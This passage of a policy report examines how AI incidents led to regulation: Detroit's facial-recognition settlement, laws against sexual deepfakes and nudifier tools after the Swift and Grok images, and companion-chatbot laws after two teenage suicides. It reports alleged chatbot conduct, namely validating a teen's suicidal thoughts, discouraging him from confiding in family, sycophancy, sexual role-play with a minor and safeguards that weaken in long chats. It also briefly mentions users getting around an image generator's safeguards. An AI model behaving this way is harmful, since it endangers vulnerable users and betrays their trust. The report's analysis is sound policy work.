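Yu and Wessler reply that police have repeatedly ignored such procedures. They also argue that even an accurate algorithm is designed to find people who look alike, and that a computer's suggestion can bias the officers and witnesses who are supposed to check it. In Detroit the burden falls mostly on Black men and boys, who made up all nine of the people police searched for with facial recognition in 2025. Better line-ups would also not address the objection that police could use an accurate system to track people at protests, although Detroit's policy separately forbids surveillance.

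Neither side can measure the harms and benefits well. The ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests by June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). That may be a small share of all searches, since New York's police alone ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. But nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have gone unnoticed, and Detroit's police have no figures on how often the technology has led to an arrest or conviction. The evidence for strict safeguards is therefore stronger than the evidence that the technology solves enough crimes to justify its risks.

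### Case record

Detroit's settlement meets the definition of a lasting change if the police's own reports count as evidence of enforcement. The earliest bans have lasted longer, but they were not made in response to the arrest.

| Case record | Detroit settlement, measured from Williams's arrest (January 2020) | Bans and moratoria elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First official response | About five months: the county prosecutor apologised in June 2020, when the case became public | San Francisco acted eight months before the arrest |
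| First binding rule | Four years and five months: the settlement of June 2024. The 2019 police policy predated the arrest | San Francisco's ban of May 2019 |
| In force in December 2026 | The settlement, which the court can enforce until June 2028 | More than 20 bans as of April 2026. Virginia and New Orleans switched to limited use in 2022; California's moratorium expired in 2023 |
| Evidence of enforcement | Searches fell from 102 in 2023 to nine in 2025; police report no violations and a completed audit | Mixed: police in San Francisco and Austin used other forces to get around bans |
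| Does the rule address the cause? | Largely: it covers the image, the line-up and the need for independent evidence | Yes where police comply, since there is no match to rely on, but bans do not improve line-ups or detective work |

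## Sexual deepfakes and the spread of laws against them

A sexual deepfake is a picture or video made or altered with AI to show a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Laws against sexual deepfakes have spread much further than the bans on police facial recognition. About ten US states had such laws in January 2024, and 46 did by January 2026.

Most of these laws punish the individual who makes or shares the image. Legislators have only recently begun to target the software used to make it. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools in 2026, and a similar European Union ban took effect on 2 December. By then, a federal appeals court had put Minnesota's law on hold.

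### From face swaps to Grok

In December 2017, Reddit users shared fake nude pictures of famous women that they had made with face-swapping software. Reddit banned their main forum two months later, and many of its 90,000 subscribers moved to the website MrDeepFakes. The early software took some skill to use, but by the early 2020s, "nudifier" apps let anyone upload a yearbook photo and get a fake nude within minutes (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

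Schoolchildren began using these apps on one another. In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had made fake nudes of them. That month in Texas, a classmate circulated fake nudes of 14-year-old Elliston Berry on Snapchat. The images stayed up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. A 2026 report cited by Ding and colleagues found that about 600 students in nearly 90 schools worldwide had been affected.

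The school cases were scattered, and each was mainly local news. The Taylor Swift images of January 2024 fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better. Sexual deepfakes of the singer spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the company removed it. Politicians and the public found out about them at the same time, and Swift's fans were already organised. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members had been getting around the safeguards on a Microsoft image generator.

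In late December 2025, X users found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photos on request. When they replied to a woman's photo with an instruction such as "put a bikini on her", Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread. One analysis counted more than 6,700 such images an hour. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Both figures include pictures of people in revealing clothes as well as nudes.

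On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. But journalists found that people could still make the images for free on Grok's website and app, and through other parts of X, according to Ding and colleagues.

A ban on tools designed to undress people in images would cover nudifier apps but not Grok, which is a general-purpose system with inadequate safeguards and whose own rules from xAI prohibit undressing real people. To cover systems like Grok, a law has to define what safeguards a company must provide or make the company liable for the results.

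### How the laws spread

Virginia and California passed the first state laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. Only about eight more states followed over the next four years. After sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread online, roughly 36 more states passed laws in two years, bringing the total to about 46. Ding and colleagues found 63 laws in 44 states in May 2026. Their state count is probably lower because they excluded laws that protect only certain groups, such as children.

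States could act quickly because they had already done most of the drafting. Almost all of them had laws against "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate pictures without consent. Virginia had extended its law simply by adding falsely created images.

Congress took longer. Days after the Swift images appeared, a group of senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it in July 2024 and again in January 2026, after the Grok images. Ding and colleagues still list only one federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act. Cruz introduced it in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

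The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms where users post content to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's report. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can penalise platforms that do not comply.

The incidents explain the timing of these laws better than the origin of the idea. Virginia's law came more than four years before the Swift images, and a member of the House had introduced a federal bill in May 2023, before the Westfield and Texas cases. But Cruz repeatedly cited Berry's experience when he argued for the Take It Down Act, and the act's 48-hour deadline addresses her complaint that Snapchat left the pictures up. Her case seems to have shaped the act's content as well as its timing.

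### Did states learn from one another?

Sean Nicholson-Crotty, a political scientist, offered an explanation for this kind of rush in *The Politics of Diffusion* (2009). Legislators can often do better by waiting to see how a policy works elsewhere. Waiting is less attractive when voters care strongly about an issue and the issue seems simple, because delay would lose them votes and they think they need no expert advice. Policies on such issues therefore spread quickly, with legislators learning little from results elsewhere.

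Laws against sharing sexual deepfakes fit that description well. The harm is easy to understand, and hardly anyone defends it in public. Most states that passed them in 2024 and 2025 could not have known whether the earlier laws were working, since prosecutions take time and nobody had a good measure of how many images there were.

The wording of the laws also suggests that states did not learn much from one another. Ding and colleagues found inconsistent terms, whereas we would expect definitions to converge if later legislatures had studied earlier laws. Several states made it a crime to create a deepfake but did not clearly define who counts as the creator, which could be the person who typed the request, the company that runs the app or the developer of the model. The inconsistency also makes word-for-word copying unlikely. States seem to have imitated one another's goal while adapting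 their own older statutes.

The states may instead have been responding independently to the same news in January 2024. One way to test whether states follow one another is a "dyadic" study, which examines pairs of states in each year to see what makes the first state move closer to the second's policy. One such study of state AI laws found that government capacity and legislative professionalism (longer sessions, better pay and more staff) mattered, but geographical proximity did not.

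The lack of a neighbour effect counts against the older view that states learn from or compete with their neighbours. It is consistent with legislators hearing about sexual deepfakes through national news and campaigns. However, distance is only a rough measure of influence, since a legislator in Minnesota can read a bill from California as easily as one from Wisconsin. Because 46 states are on the list, capacity can explain which states acted early, but not which acted at all.

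Nicholson-Crotty's theory also helps to explain why few of the laws go beyond punishing people who share fake nudes. Punishing them is simple, and nearly every state has done it, but few states have tried to decide the more complicated question of what a software company, a search engine or a payment processor should have done.

### What the laws leave out

To measure that gap, Ding and colleagues drew on more than 100 sources and identified 11 kinds of technology that help people make, spread, find or sell these images. They then checked which of these technologies each of the 63 state laws regulated. Only five laws, or 7.9 percent, explicitly applied to technology companies or products. The vast majority applied to individuals who made, requested or shared images.

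| Role | Technologies | Laws that target them, on Ding and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, and the apps and chatbots that run them | Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas for models or apps; Minnesota for apps, in a later law; none for training data |
| Distribution | Social networks, messaging services and deepfake websites | The Take It Down Act, California and New York |
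| Discovery | Deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores | None |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models; cloud, domain and login services | None |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | None |

State laws against tools that make sexual deepfakes can differ in what they cover. Tennessee's law applies to software designed to make these images, so it could cover a nudifier app that nobody has used yet. Arkansas's attorney general can sue the provider of a tool that someone has used to make them, if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Arkansas's law would be easier to apply to Grok, which is a general-purpose tool and not one designed to make such images.

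The parts of the chain that no law covers are heavily used. One researcher ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When the search combined a name with the word "deepfake", a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page 99.69 percent of the time. An audit of 85 nudifier websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures or put them in bikinis. Both companies removed dozens of them after press coverage.

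In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies asking them to cut off nudifiers and deepfake sites. The letters are not binding, but attorneys general can follow them with lawsuits under consumer law.

The number of laws does not measure how well each one works, and a few successful prosecutions might deter more people than a rule for app stores would. But prosecutors cannot enforce laws against individuals when nobody can identify the offender, and an anti-violence organisation told Minnesota legislators that more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

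### Minnesota's ban on the tools

In June 2024, Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and turned it into pornography. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Minnesota already had a law against sharing sexual deepfakes, but the women had no evidence that he had shared the images. Guistolise and two other victims asked the legislature to act against the software used to make them.

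Minnesota's law prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. That means showing an intimate body part that the original did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to the person pictured. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) explains that xAI calls this a strict-liability rule, meaning that a company is liable if a user makes such an image, even if the company did not know or had tried to prevent it.

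Legislators had introduced the bill in 2025, months before the Grok images, but the images gave them an argument for it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that one written submission at a March 2026 hearing cited the estimate of 3 million images. Both chambers passed the bill within five weeks of that hearing, with 197 votes in favour and one against. The bill might have passed anyway, given the victims' testimony, but a sudden national example probably helped.

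### The status of xAI's challenge

Minnesota's law changed status, so reports from August and October 2026 differ on whether it is in force. The governor signed it on 7 May. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 31 July, federal district judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law temporarily, and it took effect the next day.

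On 4 September, Frank also declined to block the law for the rest of the case. He held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", and that a company facing real and irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. Miller (2026) reported that Frank then refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted that request on 2 October. Its order temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The appeal was still pending in November, when Kosseff wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First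 Amendment* (2026) that it might settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can penalise it.

So the law was enforceable for about two months. No court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. Frank did not discuss xAI's chances of winning in the September ruling, according to the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and the appeals court gave no reasons for its decision. In February 2026, the same appeals court had left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force because a challenger had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The judges may have thought xAI's shorter delay was excusable or had doubts about the nudification law itself.

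The law had some effect in that time. xAI said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). A company can therefore change a nationwide product for a single state, which weakens the objection that state rules on AI are unworkable.

The US Justice Department has also intervened. In a filing on 18 August, it took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but it argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Other states may hesitate to copy Minnesota while the federal government and a wealthy company oppose its law.

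### Free-speech objections and replies

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from sharing fake nudes of others without consent. It objects to how the law does this. It argues that the ban is "content-based", meaning that it restricts expression because of what the expression shows. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and a state must then prove that no less restrictive rule would work. xAI also argues that the law is overbroad because it covers lawful images along with abusive ones.

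Strict liability makes overbreadth more serious. No filter catches everything, so a company that may owe $500,000 for each failure has a reason to block anything that resembles a prohibited image, including medical illustrations, art and satire. The definition of "nudify" also does not mention consent, so on its face it would cover a realistic nude that an adult asked an app to make of themselves.

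Minnesota replies that the law regulates a product's function, not speech. In its brief, the state compares nudification software to lock picks, whose sale expresses nothing even if the buyer uses them to reach a shelf of books. It adds that any speech belongs to Grok's users, and that xAI can hardly represent those users when it forbids them to make these images and has sued users for doing so. The state also points out that xAI is attacking the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the Constitution does not protect child sexual abuse material or obscenity.

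The last of these replies looks the strongest. The claim that the law ignores content is harder to accept, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken it without looking at what the picture shows. The state could still argue that the law survives strict scrutiny, as Minnesota's highest court found for the state's revenge porn law in 2020. But that law punished people who knowingly shared an image, and a company that tried to prevent one is in a different position.

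Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a separate objection to the Take It Down Act before it passed. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but not for removing a lawful one, so it has little reason to check a complaint carefully before the 48-hour deadline. People could exploit this to get news photos or legal pornography removed, and the Act gives the person who posted the material no way to contest its removal. Supporters answer that a fake nude can spread across a school in an afternoon, and that Berry waited months when removal was voluntary.

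These disputes partly support Romano's concern about ready-made proposals. Laws that extended the revenge porn statutes follow a model that several state supreme courts have upheld. Laws aimed at tools address the cause more directly but have less precedent, and the first to ban the tools outright was challenged in court before it took effect.

### The European ban

The EU banned nudifiers by amending its AI Act. The European Commission had proposed amendments in November 2025, weeks before the Grok images, but they did not include the ban. Legislators added it in 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum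 fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU ban avoids two of the main objections to Minnesota's because it makes an exception for consent and takes account of a company's precautions. Providers may sell a general-purpose system if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). This may make the EU rule fairer to careful companies, but it may also be slower to enforce because regulators and courts will have to decide what "adequate" means.

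Enforcement depends largely on national authorities, and some countries are not ready. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not designated a national supervisor, though new labelling rules for chatbots and manipulated images had taken effect. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI office only in mid-2026.

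On the day the ban took effect, researchers at Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, checked the ten most popular nudifier websites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine were still available in the EU. The one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One day is too soon to judge a ban, but the operators had known the date in advance, and most were evidently not worried enough to leave. The Commission sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. Those companies run the app stores and advertising platforms that American state laws do not cover.

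### Are the images harder to make or find?

Traffic to nudifier websites shows no sign of a decline. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of these sites, which had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, or about 33 million a month. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. But in October 2026, the ten sites that Agora studied received more than 38 million visits, over six million of them from the EU. The two lists contain different sites, so the figures don't establish a trend, but new or surviving sites clearly still had a large audience.

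Companies' own restrictions have had similar results. In 2025, Civitai, a website where people share AI models, banned models that imitate real people. Users copied more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. Because anyone can download and keep these models, no law or company policy can fully remove them from circulation.

Action by suppliers has sometimes worked better. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it shut down in May 2025 because, according to the site, a service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store over sexualised deepfakes. xAI now says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people. No statute required either supplier to act, and another supplier could have chosen differently.

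The Take It Down Act may help victims even if the number of new images keeps growing, because it requires platforms to remove images that are reported. A fair test would compare how long platforms took to remove reported images before and after May 2026. That comparison would miss images that people keep on their phones or share in private chats, as often happens in schools.

### Case record

The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions meet this report's definition of a lasting change because they are still in force almost three years after the Swift images and federal prosecutors have begun to use them. The responses to Grok are too recent to qualify.

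| Case record | School cases and Swift images, measured from January 2024 | Grok images, measured from late December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First official response | Within days: a White House statement and a Senate bill | About a week: India's IT ministry ordered X on 2 January 2026 to fix Grok. Indonesia became the first country to block it on 10 January |
| First binding rule | Within months in some states; 16 months for the Take It Down Act | About seven months: Minnesota's ban took effect in August 2026. The EU ban followed after 11 months |
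| In force in December 2026 | Laws in at least 46 states and both parts of the Take It Down Act | The EU ban. Minnesota's law has been on hold since 2 October |
| Evidence of enforcement | Early federal prosecutions; San Francisco's lawsuit used older laws | Information requests from the European Commission; nine of ten leading nudifier sites still online when the ban took effect |
| Does the rule address the cause? | Partly: the laws punish sharing and speed up removal, but few apply to the tools | Largely in design, since both bans target the tools, but one is suspended and the other has barely begun |

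## Teenage suicides and the rules for companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can sustain a human-like relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT this way. Two American families who lost teenage sons to suicide have sued the companies whose chatbots the boys used. Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026.

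A fake nude is itself evidence of what someone did to the person pictured, but a chatbot's part in a suicide is much harder to establish. No court has found that a chatbot caused either boy's death.

### The two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the app Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had engaged her son in sexual role-play and posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

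Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, a federal judge let the suit proceed, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. She dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a case. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' lawsuits, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, Fortune (2026) reported.

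Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for homework, came to validate his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They blame the chatbot's human-like manner and its sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user). They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and say OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocked requests for copyrighted material.

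OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's lawyers said Adam had reported having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. They also argued that he had broken the terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

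ChatGPT could have made a hundred referrals and also given the replies that the family describes. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. A chatbot might therefore recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and give a harmful answer many messages later.

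The Raine case is still pending. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 similar cases against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By August, the court had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs.

### From lawsuit to statute

Garcia's complaint made public some of a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, which legislators do not normally see. It gave reporters and politicians a specific event to respond to, as Deanna Amato's case did for Robodebt.

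Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 243 on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. She appeared with him at a press conference and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to his office, so the influence of the Setzer case is unusually easy to trace. Adam Raine died after Padilla introduced the bill, so his death could not have prompted it. But Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that his death drew more attention to the bill, as did leaked Meta documents about "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025.

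Federal officials reacted faster to the Raine lawsuit but have done less. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they assess and limit harm to children. Such an inquiry gathers information but imposes no safety duties. Five days later, Garcia asked senators to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to protect the state liability laws that families were using. More than a year later, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

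The companies changed their products before any of these rules took effect. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, and OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. The threat of damages probably contributed, but the companies also faced bad publicity and the prospect of legislation.

Lawsuits are a less reliable way to find out what happened than an inquiry like the Robodebt royal commission, which a settlement could not have stopped. Because the Setzer case was settled, no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeals court will review the ruling on free speech. Garcia also testified that Character Technologies had kept her from seeing her son's last messages by claiming they were trade secrets.

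### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains these main duties:

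- **Disclosure.** A company must say clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable user would otherwise be misled. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- **Protection of minors.** If the company knows that a user is under 18, it must say that the user is talking to AI and repeat this at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
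- **A suicide protocol.** The company may not offer the chatbot at all unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details.
- **Reporting.** From July 2027, the company must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made and what protocols it uses.
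- **The right to sue.** Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order, legal costs and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The act assigns no agency to enforce these duties, so enforcement depends mainly on injured people who are willing to sue.

### The veto and the laws of 2026

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit exchanges with them. Developers can't guarantee that a chatbot will never produce such output, so a cautious company might have excluded minors altogether. Newsom called the conduct "abhorrent" but said the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

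The next proposal was a ballot measure from Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI, a company facing the lawsuits. Other child safety groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to the way the two had bypassed the legislature, and the sponsors dropped it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Padilla's SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

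Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. A company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot and limit how the chatbot behaves towards them. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

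Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's specific duties towards minors, but that most of the new duties start on 1 July. For six months, California will apparently not require the three-hour reminders or their replacement, though the general disclosure rule and the suicide protocol will continue.

New York regulated companion chatbots before California did, through a 2025 law with similar disclosure and safety rules. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which draws on the language of the bill that Newsom vetoed. It prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot feature, including flattery, encouragement to keep secrets and claims to have emotions, for minors and for users whose age the company has not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York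 Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

Only SB 243, New York's first law and a law in Hawaii are in effect in December 2026. New York's second law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists nine more states whose laws take effect that year. These laws have spread quickly, though more slowly than the deepfake laws.

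There is no clear sign that anyone has won a penalty or judgment under these laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, but under consumer protection law. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and of using sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Three of the eight states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, had passed chatbot laws that were not yet in effect.

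### How well the duties fit the alleged failures

The families describe chatbots that fostered dependence, agreed with despairing users and became less safe as conversations went on. SB 243 addresses little of this. The provisions of Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), match the allegations much more closely.

| Alleged cause | SB 243 | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
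| Emotional dependence | A break reminder every three hours | By default, one hour per session, two hours a day and no memory of earlier chats; measures against simulated romance and encouraging emotional reliance |
| Agreement with the user | No specific duty | Measures against "excessive praise or flattery" |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | A suicide protocol, with no requirement to test it in long conversations | Session limits, risk assessment before release and, later, independent audits |
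| No adult learns of the danger | No specific duty | If a threat is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line |

If OpenAI's count of referrals is right, requiring referrals would have changed little in Adam Raine's case unless the protocol also prevented the replies that his parents complain about. The rule on sexual content covers only images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, so it may miss the written role-play that Garcia describes.

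Reminders have a similar weakness. Garcia cites reports that Character.AI users average just over two hours a day on the app, so many would never see a three-hour reminder. It is also unclear whether users mistake the chatbot for a person. The committee quotes Fraser and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that people often know a companion is not real and still find the relationship meaningful.

The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. A 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which the committee cites, found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. After a single sycophantic exchange, participants were less willing to repair a conflict, yet users trusted such systems more and wanted to keep using them. The study concerned disputes between people, not suicide, but it suggests that companies have a commercial reason not to fix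 the problem.

Adam's Law may not fully cover a chatbot that agrees with a teenager that life is hopeless. A June 2026 draft would have restricted "excessively sycophantic" responses, which it defined in terms of validating what a user wants. The final text refers instead to praise and flattery, and agreeing that life is hopeless is neither. However, a separate provision against encouraging suicidal thoughts might apply.

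Little research has tested whether safeguards hold up in long conversations. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, but the researchers had not tested back-and-forth conversations, where OpenAI says its training can fail. In May 2026, OpenAI announced safeguards designed to recognise risk that builds up over time. They are the most direct response to the alleged failure, and no chatbot statute specifically required them. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports a 39 percent improvement in one model's replies in suicide and self-harm cases. That figure comes from OpenAI's tests and does not measure what happened to users.

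SB 243's annual reports will not settle the matter either, because a rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting distress. The audits under Adam's Law should reveal more, but the first are not due until 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of many specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

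### Acting before causation is proved

Suicide usually has several causes, and a chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Minnesota's attorney general reported in 2025 that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, so some who die by suicide will have used one even if it played no part. A rule based on a few such cases could also do harm. Some users with little human support turn to chatbots for comfort, and a company that fears liability may end a conversation just when a teenager is willing to talk.

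Free-speech advocates also argue, as in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The committee's staff reply that a chatbot generates text that no person chose, so restricting it need not restrict anyone's expression. Higher courts have not settled this question. Vagueness is a more immediate problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Levy that New York's new law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

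Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. The best kind may never exist, because researchers cannot ethically expose suicidal teenagers to a chatbot they believe to be dangerous. Lawsuits take years, and the Setzer case ended without a finding. OpenAI has, however, acknowledged one of the alleged failures.

The argument for acting early is strongest for duties that would do little harm if chatbots turn out not to be a cause, such as crisis referrals, testing in long conversations and preserving records. Adam's Law requires companies to keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years, which should also make later claims easier to judge. The argument is weaker for excluding minors or forbidding emotional support, because some teenagers could lose something that helps them. Newsom made roughly this distinction when he vetoed AB 1064, although the time limits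 and emotional restrictions he signed a year later go well beyond referrals, testing and record-keeping.

### Case record

SB 243 is still in force more than two years after Setzer's death, but it does not yet count as a lasting change because there is no evidence that it has been enforced. The response to Raine's death is too recent to count as one.

| Case record | Sewell Setzer, measured from February 2024 | Adam Raine, measured from April 2025 |
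|---|---|---|
| First official response | Within a year: SB 243, introduced three months after the lawsuit | About five months: the federal inquiry and Senate hearing, both within three weeks of the lawsuit |
| First binding rule | About 22 months: SB 243 took effect in January 2026. New York's first law came slightly earlier, without as clear a link to the case | About 21 months: Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027 |
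| In force in December 2026 | SB 243, except its reporting duty, and the first New York law | Nothing specific to the case yet |
| Evidence of enforcement | No known penalty or judgment under the chatbot laws; a private settlement without admission of liability | The family's lawsuit is pending; eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer law |
| Does the rule address the cause? | Slightly: it requires referrals and reminders but barely touches dependence or written sexual role-play | Largely in design, if the allegations are right: it covers dependence, flattery and long sessions, but nobody has shown that its limits prevent self-harm |

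## Gemini's historical images and the United States federal AI contract clause

The laws on companion chatbots apply to companies that serve the public. A government can also set terms for AI as a customer, by refusing to buy systems that do not meet them. The US government began doing this in 2025 to keep political bias out of the AI it uses. It justified the policy partly by citing a February 2024 incident in which Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of historical people with the wrong race or sex, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Nobody was injured, arrested or wrongly billed in the incident.

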